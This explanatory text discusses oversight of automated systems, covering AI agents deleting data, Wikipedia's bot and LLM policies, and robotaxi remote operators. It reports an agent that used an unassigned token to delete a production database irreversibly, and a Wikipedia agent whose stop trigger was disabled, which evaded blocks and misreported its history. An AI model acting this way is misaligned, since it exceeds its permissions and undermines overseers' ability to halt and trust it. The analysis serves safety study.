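Yue had to run to the Mac mini because the stop that worked was there. If her email provider let her withdraw an app's access from any device, she could have used her phone to cut off the agent. A user needs to find and try such a control beforehand, because three minutes of mass deletion leaves little time to look for it.

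Even a good stop control may not stop everything the agent has started. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* tells users to ask the agent to end background processes, so stopping them depends on the agent again.

How much a halt can save depends on how the damage accumulates. If an agent deletes *r* emails a minute and its user needs *t* minutes to notice and reach a working control, it deletes about *r·t* emails before it stops. At 100 a minute, the agent deletes 400 emails in a four-minute delay, but the halt saves the rest of the inbox. If a single request deletes everything, halting the agent after that request saves nothing.

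### PocketOS's nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its agent deleted the database on the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, reported this in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he published the next day. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date for the deletion.

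Crane was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By his account, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway. The agent looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and its attached backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

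In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab published the same command and confirmed that the agent had found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that Railway had carried out the request immediately. The nine-second figure and the token's original purpose come from Crane.

Crane also published what he called the agent's confession. When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. The text is some evidence that those rules were in the agent's instructions, and Crane says they match Cursor's rules and his own. It is a weak explanation of why the agent deleted the data, because the model wrote it afterwards.

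Crane doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask for permission before running commands. A permission prompt might not have prevented the deletion, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits and didn't contain the word "production".

### Limiting the damage in advance

Crane says he created the token to add and remove web domains, and that Railway never warned him it could delete volumes. He describes every Railway token as all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. He admits, though, that Railway's design didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

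Both have a point. A token limited to staging should have prevented this deletion. But the limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, and Crane also wanted to restrict what it could do. He would presumably have needed a production token to manage his live service's domains, and that token might still have been able to delete the database. Railway's finer permissions are for outside apps that users authorize to act for them.

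Nobody had given the agent this token for its task. In practice, an agent can use any credential it can read, so the user has to check for forgotten tokens as well as choose the right one. Railway's newer connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens that aren't stored in a file, and lets the user choose which projects the tool can reach. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

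Yue's task was easier to restrict. The agent only had to read emails and suggest which ones to delete, so read-only access would have been enough. With that access, the worst it could have done after losing her instruction was suggest the wrong emails.

When a task does require a destructive right, the service can ask a person to confirm each use of it. Crane proposes that the person type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. Typing a name slows people down, but an agent can do it instantly. An agent with access to email, like Yue's, could open the message and click the link, so the request has to arrive somewhere the agent can't reach. It should also state what will be deleted, for example "PocketOS production database, in use now, with all attached backups". Companies seldom delete live databases, so these requests are less likely to cause approval fatigue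 than a prompt for every command.

Crane similarly describes written rules like the ones his agent broke as "advisory, not enforcing". A rule enforced by the token system or the cloud provider applies regardless of how the model interprets its instructions.

### Recovering the database

Railway already gave customers 48 hours to recover a volume deleted in its dashboard, but a deletion request sent directly by software, like the agent's, took effect at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same type of request. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. The post mentions no AI agent, which suggests that people can make this mistake without one.

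Railway had documented the behaviour, and it wasn't unusual. Akamai, another cloud provider, also warns in its manual *Delete a volume* that deleting a volume cannot be undone, but such a warning helps only if whoever sends the request reads it first.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post within ten minutes. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a backup from three months earlier. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars that the rental companies no longer had a record of. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

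PocketOS got its data back on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Cooper agree the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. It had taken about two days to reach someone who could get the database restored, so a tested emergency contact might have helped PocketOS more than faster storage.

According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups. He also says the deletion made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Based on the dashboard and Railway's own manual, Crane had good reason to think he had lost all his recent data. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy the team restored.

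### What a 48-hour delay covers

After the incident, Railway extended the delay to volume deletions requested by software and to the volumes' backups. Abdelwahab writes that all deletions now wait 48 hours, but later replies on Railway's help forum describe exceptions.

| What the user does | 48-hour delay? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a volume in the dashboard | Yes |
| Deletes a volume through a software request | Yes, since April 2026 |
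| Deletes a whole project from the command line | No, according to a reply in June 2026 |
| Wipes a volume without deleting it | No |
| Deletes data inside the database | No |

In *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, whoszsubham (2026) reported losing live customer data while clearing away empty projects. The employee who replied said that project deletions by command line or software request were still immediate and permanent. This contradicts Abdelwahab, unless the repair covered only individual volumes or the employee was relying on old information.

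An agent with ordinary access to a database can cause much the same loss by deleting data inside it, without triggering the delay. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes a database command that destroyed a business's bookings and financial records. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help, but was told that the volume was intact and that Railway could not reverse a command inside it.

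Forty-eight hours is also short. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed within minutes, but staff returning to work on Monday would have found the deletion too late. The people responsible also have to know how to restore the data. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a customer tried to reconnect a deleted volume by command and failed. The way to recover it was through a link that Railway had emailed to the administrators. The customer learned this only after losing the data, which was used only for development.

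### Backups that survive the same mistake

A backup protects data only if deleting the data doesn't also delete the backup. Railway's *Backups* manual warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A customer therefore needs at least one copy that is stored outside the volume and can be deleted only with a credential the agent cannot find.

A copy with another provider also protects against failures at the first one. In May 2024 Google Cloud deleted an Australian fund's infrastructure, but the fund kept its data because it also had a backup elsewhere, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). The outlet republished the article after Google Cloud blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026 and took the company offline. A Railway customer whose only backups were at Railway would presumably have had to wait for it to come back online.

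Backup frequency also affects how much data a company can lose. With daily backups, it loses at most 24 hours of changes, and 12 on average. PocketOS's usable copy was three months old. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If an agent corrupts a table and nobody notices for five weeks, only a monthly backup can still contain the correct version.

Staff can confirm that a backup works only by restoring it. Railway's procedure makes this fairly safe, because it places the restored volume beside the old one and shows the change for review before it takes effect. Staff can practise on a test copy, check that recent bookings are there, and time the exercise, including finding the person with permission to restore the backup.

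### When the aim is to remove something

Deletion is also a remedy, as when the benefits office in the earlier example wants to erase a false income figure that its AI system created, along with every copy. Delays and backups make this harder. The figure may stay in a backup for three months, and if the office restores that backup after some other accident, the error returns. The office needs a list of its deletions so that it can repeat them after a restore.

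A reasonable compromise is to take the record out of use at once and destroy it later. Staff and software can no longer act on the false figure, but an authorized person can retrieve it if the removal was a mistake. The delay still has a drawback. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes a customer who wanted a volume gone but had to wait, because it still counted towards the storage limit.

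Someone also has to check that deleted data is really gone. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer reported that the company's tools confirmed a deletion while the volume remained, and that the company kept charging for it. A false confirmation would be much worse for a disclosed medical file. An office should search for the record after deleting it and ask other departments to do the same with their copies. Wikipedia's public version history also lets its editors remove text without losing it.

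### What no rollback can undo

Restoring a database from a backup does not undo what has happened outside it since the backup was made. When PocketOS loaded its three-month-old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to sort out. Recovering Friday's data presumably helped, but PocketOS may then have had to merge it with the bookings its customers had entered since.

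| Action | What someone can do afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Send a correction | The recipient has read it, forwarded it or acted on it |
| Making a payment | Request a refund | Bank charges, or a recipient who won't return the money |
| Disclosing a password or token | Replace it | Whatever a stranger did or copied before the change |
| Disclosing a medical record | Ask the recipient to erase it | The recipient knows what it contained |

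A delay before such an action can give people time to cancel it. If the software holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, a user can cancel a wrong one before it reaches the recipient. If a payment is scheduled for the next morning, an accountant has the evening to catch a mistake. The delay has to suit the work, since a warning about a gas leak can't wait until morning. Someone also has to check the queue before the delay ends.

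Disclosure is harder to delay, because an agent may send a secret as part of a request that looks routine. Limiting the agent's access helps more here, because an agent that has never had access to a password or a patient's file cannot reveal it.

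## Wikipedia: reviewing, reverting and deleting machine-made edits

Volunteers write and maintain the English Wikipedia, and almost anyone can edit most of its articles. Edits normally appear immediately, before anyone has checked them. This works fairly well because the software keeps the old version, so undoing a bad edit usually takes less effort than making it. Automated programs, or bots, have edited the site since 2002, and the volunteers have developed rules for approving, watching and stopping them. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they have also had to handle text from large language models (LLMs), which takes much less effort to produce than to check.

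### One edit, from saving to removal

Suppose an editor asks a chatbot to expand the article on a railway bridge and pastes in the result. One sentence says that the bridge opened in 1911 and cites a newspaper report. The report is real, but it gives the year as 1921.

When the editor saves the page, a new line appears in the article's revision history with the time, the account and the size of the change. Anyone can open this history, select two versions and see the differences highlighted. The history goes back years, whereas the AI Act lets companies delete some logs after six months.

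Other editors may notice the edit on their watchlists, which show recent changes to the pages they follow. Some volunteers scan recent changes across the whole site, and patrollers review newly created articles. If nobody follows the bridge article, the wrong year could stay there for a long time.

Someone who notices the wrong year can correct it, or revert the whole edit by restoring the previous version. Any editor, logged in or not, can revert an edit from the page's history, as a participant explains on Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, *Bot policy/Archive 29* (2020). If the first editor objects, the two should settle the matter on the article's discussion page rather than keep reverting each other.

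Only administrators, experienced editors given extra powers by the community, can delete an entire article. Editors first discuss contested cases, usually for a week. In a quicker procedure, someone proposes the deletion and an administrator carries it out if nobody objects within a set time. In speedy deletion, an administrator removes a page at once because it meets a fixed criterion. Anyone who disagrees can ask that administrator to reconsider, or appeal to a forum called deletion review. Administrators can still read and restore deleted pages.

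| Capacity | How it works on Wikipedia | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Revision history and comparison of versions | Anyone |
| Challenge | Discussion pages and deletion review | Almost anyone |
| Correct | Editing the faulty sentence | Almost anyone |
| Override | Reverting to an earlier version | Almost anyone |
| Delete | Removing the page | Administrators, often at another editor's request |
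| Halt | Blocking an account or switching off a bot | Mostly administrators |

Unlike the advisers in the Polish job centres, Wikipedia's editors have no managers to discourage them from overriding machine-made edits, but they also have no duty to review them. The revision history doesn't record when someone examines an edit and leaves it unchanged, so an edit that has survived for a month may have been checked carefully by several people or by no one.

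A comparison of versions also shows only what changed. For the bridge article, it would show a tidy new sentence with a reference. A reviewer would have to read the newspaper report to catch the error.

### Rules for bots

A faulty bot can repeat one mistake on thousands of pages. Wikipedia's bot policy therefore requires bot operators to get approval for each task from the Bot Approvals Group, whose members are volunteers with programming experience. The operator must show that the bot is harmless and useful, and that editors agree the task is worth doing. The group then usually approves a short trial, during which the operator reviews the bot's edits and fixes its mistakes.

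A bot edits from its own account, which must be recognizable as automated and identify the operator. The operator is responsible for repairing any damage, so other editors don't have to argue about whether the programmer, the software or the data was at fault.

Once the group has approved a bot, its edits disappear from the default list of recent changes, so the trial may be the last time that many people look closely at its work. The policy asks operators to run most tasks slowly enough for others to review the edits, usually at no more than 20 edits a minute. But a bot working at that speed all day makes 28,800 edits, which would take 80 hours to read at ten seconds each, so reviewers can only take samples. The limit is more useful for containing damage, since a fault that someone notices within an hour can have affected at most 1,200 pages.

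Wikipedia's policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling. An apparent misspelling may be part of a quotation, for example, and no programmer can foresee every such case. The policy allows an exception if the operator can show that no errors will occur, or if editors have agreed to let the bot run unsupervised. Its example is a bot that reverts vandalism with an error rate the community accepts.

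Many bots have a stop button on their user page, which editors should try first. If there is no button, or the matter is urgent, they can ask an administrator to block the bot's account. A stop button may work only if the bot's own program responds to it, but Wikipedia's servers enforce a block whatever the program does, just as an email service enforces a user's withdrawal of an agent's access.

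The policy also covers people who edit like bots. In a dispute over careless, high-speed edits, it does not matter whether a bot, a person using a script or a person working by hand made them. The edits have to stop, or an administrator may block the account.

### ClueBot NG and its threshold

ClueBot NG, which has run since 2010, is the best-known bot that reverts vandalism. It checks people's edits and undoes those it classifies as malicious, usually within seconds, and people in turn oversee the bot.

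According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot learns from edits that volunteers have labelled as vandalism or constructive. It calculates how often each added word and two-word phrase occurs in the two groups. A neural network combines these results with other statistics about a new edit to produce a score between 0 and 1. The bot reverts the edit if the score is above a threshold.

The maintainers decide what share of constructive edits the bot may wrongly revert, and the software finds the threshold that catches the most vandalism within that limit. For this calculation they use edits that at least two people have reviewed and that were not used in training. In 2024 the limit was 0.1%, and the bot caught about 40% of vandalism. At an earlier limit of 0.25%, it had caught about 55%.

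The table applies these rates to an invented batch of 10,000 constructive edits and 500 acts of vandalism.

| Limit on wrongful reverts | Vandalism caught | Vandalism missed | Constructive edits reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 275 | 225 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 300 | 10 |

The stricter setting spares 15 constructive edits and lets through 75 more acts of vandalism, or five for each edit spared. It is the better choice if a wrongful revert does more harm than five acts of vandalism that people have to find themselves. This seems plausible, because an insult in an article annoys readers only until someone removes it, but a newcomer whose first good-faith edit is reverted within seconds may never return. The ratio depends on how common vandalism is. With 100 acts of vandalism instead of 500, the stricter setting would let through only one more for each constructive edit spared.

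The bot makes fewer wrongful reverts than these rates imply, because it then exempts people on a list of trusted users and people who have made many edits and received few warnings. The remaining mistakes therefore fall mainly on newcomers, who are also the least likely to know how to complain.

Someone whose edit the bot wrongly removed can simply make it again, because the bot normally reverts the same person on the same page only once a day. An Uber driver whose account the software had suspended could not just start driving again. The editor can also remove the bot's warning and report the mistake, and the maintainers will try to find its cause. But vandals can repeat their edits too, and then a person has to catch them.

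In Wikipedia's bot approval request for ClueBot NG, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), an editor posted examples of good-faith edits that the bot had reverted. The developer replied that such mistakes were inevitable, and that editors had generally accepted a rate of 0.25% in exchange for removing over half of all vandalism. An agreed limit makes these disputes much easier to settle, because editors can judge the bot by whether its error rate exceeds it rather than by a single bad revert.

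The figure depends on the quality of the data behind it. At one point the maintainers found that the program collecting edits for training produced slightly different data from the program feeding the live bot, which may have made the bot much less effective. They fixed the mismatch and retrained the bot. People reviewing individual reverts would probably not have found the cause.

An administrator can switch ClueBot NG off by changing the content of a particular page to "False" or by blocking the bot's account. Other editors can report a malfunction on the administrators' noticeboard. Stopping the bot prevents more wrongful reverts, but vandalism then stays visible until people deal with it.

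### Rules on AI-written text

A chatbot's article on an obscure battle is harder to recognize than vandalism usually is. In August 2025 Wikipedia's volunteers adopted a speedy deletion criterion, G15, for LLM-generated pages that no human has reviewed. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, it covers pages that contain phrases addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", and pages with invented references or irrelevant ones, such as research on beetles in an article about computer science.

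These signs are evidence that nobody read the text properly, which is more useful to know than who or what wrote it. Someone who had read the page and looked up its references would have removed the chatbot's greeting and noticed the reference about beetles. G15 in effect tests whether human oversight was only nominal, so a careful editor who used an LLM and checked everything would pass.

Editors also look for stylistic habits, such as too many dashes, the word "moreover" or curly quotation marks. But *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* reports that these signs alone cannot justify speedy deletion. One reason is that people misjudge style. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* says that heavy users of LLMs can tell whether an article is AI-generated about 90% of the time, while people who rarely use them do little better than chance. The guide concludes that an expert who tags ten pages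 has probably falsely accused one editor.

That conclusion is too optimistic unless about half of the pages are AI-generated. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, used detection software to estimate that at least 5% of pages created in August 2024 contained AI-generated text. Suppose an expert with 90% accuracy checks 1,000 new pages, of which 50 are AI-generated. The expert correctly tags 45 of these and wrongly tags 95 of the other 950, so about two thirds of the tags are wrong. The share of AI text may be much higher by now, and patrollers do better if they judge only pages that look suspicious for another reason, but style is still weak evidence by itself.

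The rules on writing with LLMs became much stricter within four months. On 24 November 2025, editors adopted a short guideline against using LLMs to create new articles from scratch (Willison, 2025). It did not cover adding paragraphs to existing articles. On 20 March 2026, they replaced it with a ban on using LLMs to generate or rewrite any article content. According to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and most supported the change. In *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) report that the editor who proposed the change described a shift from "cautious optimism" to "genuine worry".

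The ban has two exceptions. Editors may use an LLM to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia. For copyedits, Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the conditions that a human must review the suggestions and the LLM must not add content of its own. In both cases the output is easier to check because the editor can compare it with an original. If an LLM wrote a paragraph from scratch, an editor can only check it against the cited sources, one at a time.

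Some people naturally write like an LLM, so editors enforcing the guideline should also consider whether the text complies with content policies and look at the person's other recent edits, as heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains. Since 24 September 2026, the English Wikipedia's visual editor has also shown a warning when someone pastes text that carries traces of a major chatbot. The warning takes no reviewer time, though anyone who wants to evade it can presumably retype the text.

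### An AI agent with its own account

In March 2026 patrollers found an AI agent editing Wikipedia on its own. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that the account wrote about AI safety and forecasting and created several articles, including a competent one on a project called Long Bets. On 6 March, patrollers flagged its writing as AI-generated. When they raised this with the account, it replied that it was an agent built with Claude and OpenClaw. Its user page now included a promise to take responsibility for verifying its content.

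Despite this promise, the bot policy still required an approved task and a human operator to repair any damage. One editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature that stops Claude models. The agent stopped posting, and another editor blocked the account.

Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own discussion page. Some days later an editor asked there what the agent's purpose had been, and it answered at length, naming a person as its operator. An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect, and the agent wrote a complaint accusing the editor of harassment. Judging by changes to the agent's public code, the operator had altered the program between the two attempts. Administrators then removed the account's access to its discussion page as well, which ended its editing.

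The string of characters worked only as long as the operator let it. The block worked without the operator's consent, but it applied only to the account, so whoever ran TomWikiAssist could open another and tell the agent not to identify itself. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used internet connections that disguised where it was running. Administrators blocked it too.

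The agent's blog is an unreliable account of what happened. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned*, the agent wrote on its blog that the operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it chose the articles and made the changes without human approval. It also wrote that it had been editing for weeks, while The Wikipedian dates its first edits to the first week of March. Anyone can check the dates, because Wikipedia lists every edit an account has made and when, but the list doesn't show how much the operator was involved. Some editors suspected that a person was pretending to be an agent, though others pointed out that editors would have had to respond the same way in either case.

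The older bot rules fit such agents badly because they were written for fast, repetitive editing. An agent can work at a human pace on a different article each day, so editors may not notice it unless its text seems machine-written.

In June 2026, Wikipedia's cofounder Jimmy Wales said that AI was not trustworthy enough to edit articles directly, but could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, according to AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. A wrong alert wastes a few minutes of an editor's time, which is better than a wrong sentence in an article, provided that there aren't too many alerts.

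### Checking costs more than writing

Wikipedia has always depended on what its page on large language models describes as an informal social contract, under which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. A long article with 20 references used to be a sign of that effort, but with an LLM a person can now produce one in a couple of minutes without opening any sources.

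If an article takes two minutes to generate, and a volunteer needs four minutes to find each of its 20 sources and compare it with the text, one person can generate 30 articles in an hour that take 40 hours to check. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes someone saying that mass-produced bogus content is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly".

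By March 2026, more and more reports to administrators concerned LLMs, and editors "were being overwhelmed", according to a quotation in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The number of reports is an imperfect measure of the workload because it also rises when people become more alert to AI text. The hours volunteers spend checking would be a better measure, but volunteers don't record them.

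The volunteers have responded by making removal easier. Administrators have a tool that deletes many of an account's new pages at once. Since January 2025 it has covered pages created in the previous 90 days, up from 30, according to Wikimedia's *Tech News* (2025). The tool deletes whole pages, so it doesn't help with paragraphs added to existing articles.

Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors may revert a series of someone's edits without reviewing each one if they have established that the person has a history of AI use. The person must be blocked or largely inactive, and the edits must match the timing and pattern of others that were very likely AI-generated. Anyone currently blocked must have had time to appeal, usually about a week. Each removal must include a link to the discussion that justifies it and an invitation to restore the text.

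If only this person wrote an article, an editor adds a notice proposing its deletion. If the notice is still there after five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions hold and deletes the page. Like the cloud provider's 48-hour delay, the wait leaves time to notice a mistake, but the page stays public in the meantime, so any reader can object.

Anyone may reverse a removal, but must first review the text and its sources and take responsibility for them. This moves the work of checking from the people who want to remove the text to whoever wants to keep it. Once the discussion has established the pattern, reverting 30 articles at a minute each takes half an hour instead of 40 hours. If ten of them were sound, Wikipedia loses those ten until somebody checks and restores them.

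Removing text unread would be indefensible for benefit applications or insurance claims, where the person affected needs a decision on their own case. It is easier to defend on Wikipedia, because nobody is entitled to an article and an administrator can restore the text. It is still unfair to an honest editor who has stopped contributing and isn't there to object. The 90% detection rate is a reason to base the initial finding on several of a person's edits, and on sources that someone has opened, rather than on an impression of their style.

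These measures work best against careless people. Errors like the bridge's opening year are harder to deal with because the sentence contains no chatbot greeting and cites a real publication. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, describes in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* how its staff spot-checked new editors' citations. It has since warned that the cited source often doesn't support text from generative AI. Better models make fewer of these errors, but a reviewer then has to open more sources to find each one, and may reasonably stop looking.

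### Copies and private records

Copies of a Wikipedia article can remain online after the article is deleted or corrected. Administrators can remove the Long Bets article's text from view, but The Wikipedian notes that web archives still hold a copy. Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to republish its articles, and AI companies use them as training data. If a website copies the bridge article while it contains the wrong year, a later revert won't change the copy. A chatbot may then repeat the wrong year, and another editor may find the copy and cite it as a source.

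Reverting a Wikipedia edit leaves the reverted text in the page's public history. This is useful if the edit contained a wrong date, because later readers can see what happened and who fixed it, but it would be harmful if the edit contained someone's home address or medical diagnosis. Administrators can hide individual versions from the public, and a small group of specially appointed editors can hide them from administrators too, but someone may already have copied the details.

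The benefits office could adopt Wikipedia's supervised trials and named operators, but not its open version history. If the software put another applicant's medical letter in a woman's file, an ordinary revert would leave that letter in the file's history for every caseworker to read. The office would have to let fewer people open old versions than the current one, and it would need a way to erase a version completely.

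The office could not rely on strangers either, as Wikipedia does. A railway enthusiast can correct the bridge's opening year without being asked, but only a few people are allowed to see a woman's bank statements. The office has to assign one of them to check the file and pay for the time it takes.

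## Robotaxis: remote staff and the meaning of a safe stop

Companies that run self-driving cars also have to pay the people who oversee them, and they have given each person more and more cars to oversee. In 2018 Uber had an employee behind the wheel of every car it tested on public roads. By February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Stopping a car proved more complicated than it sounds, and the job changed from watching the road to answering queries the cars send.

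### Tempe: one driver, one car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

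| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back emergency braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
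| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded its record of her movement, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. Uber built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the driver to handle real emergencies. But the car did not alert the driver when the pause began.

She had a clear view, full control of the car and three weeks of training, but she wasn't paying attention. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up one second before the crash. At 44 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes as hard as that road allowed needs about 51 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in 2.6 seconds at that speed.

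The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. She had already completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, which would make it hard for anyone to stay attentive. Uber filmed its drivers but seldom checked the videos unless someone had reported a problem. Until late 2017, a second employee had sat in the passenger seat to record unusual events. A colleague there would probably have objected to the driver watching a television show, but Uber had since given both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars.

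The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's software drove. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. In Volvo's later simulations, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her path and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Even so, Uber had removed an automatic safeguard and relied in an emergency on a person whose attention could lapse. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, kept Volvo's braking on and put a second employee back in the car.

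### San Francisco, 2023: a car that stopped and then moved

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the car's software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over. The woman was still under the car, which dragged her 20 feet and injured her severely.

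Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, since a car stopped in traffic may cause another crash. In this case, staying stopped was the safest option, but the car moved. No one was inside who could have heard the woman or looked under the car.

Regulators had to rely on Cruise to learn what had happened, and some of its early reports said only that the car had stopped after hitting her. In meetings the next day, Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second video that included the dragging. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that transmission problems "impeded or prevented" regulators from seeing the dragging, and that Cruise did not point it out aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) claimed the video it saw left out the dragging, according to Luu's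 notes on the review. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead. Smith (2024), a law professor, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report leaves out GM's internal discussions. Whatever Cruise intended, it had a complete recording, and the regulators still came away without learning the most important fact. A regulator is better off receiving the file, with a written account of each movement the car made, than watching the recording over a video call.

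### Advising or driving

When a driverless car needs human help today, it usually contacts remote staff, who may be in another country. They can either advise the software, which decides whether to follow the advice, or drive the car themselves. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies which of these their staff do. The table summarizes five of the replies.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Can they drive the car? |
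|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information and advice | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the car's own | No |
| Zoox | Assess a scene and suggest a path | No |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest a path | No, apart from a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car forwards or back | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

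There is a safety reason for giving advisers weaker powers. Steering a vehicle over a mobile connection is dangerous if the picture arrives late, whereas onboard software can reject advice that no longer fits the road. Aurora (2026) says its trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers. In its reply, Tesla defended direct control as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo replied that staff had never used its 2 mph tool outside training.

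Waymo's remote staff wait in a pool until a request comes in, usually answer within seconds, and then return to the pool. They do not watch the cars continuously, so they lack the Tempe driver's chance to see a danger before the software detects it. If a Waymo car misjudges a situation without detecting any uncertainty, it sends no request, so nothing prompts the staff to look.

Waymo's figures work out to about 43 cars for each person on duty, although not every car is on the road at once. The company declined to give Senator Markey its staffing ratios or say how often cars request help, calling both confidential, though it logs and audits every interaction. Markey's office (2026) criticized a "stunning lack of transparency" across the industry. The public could learn little from a ratio alone, because one person can easily support 43 cars that each need brief help once a day, but not if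 they all need it at once.

### The power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

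A car that asked for confirmation would not cross until a member of staff replied. That person was therefore in the loop at that moment, although Waymo calls the reply advice. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) says that the cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

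Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and that Waymo logged as needing outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so the figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in a city hearing summary written by SFCTA, the county transport authority, counts stops rather than cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of all the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to fetch it. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, so most crossings evidently went well.

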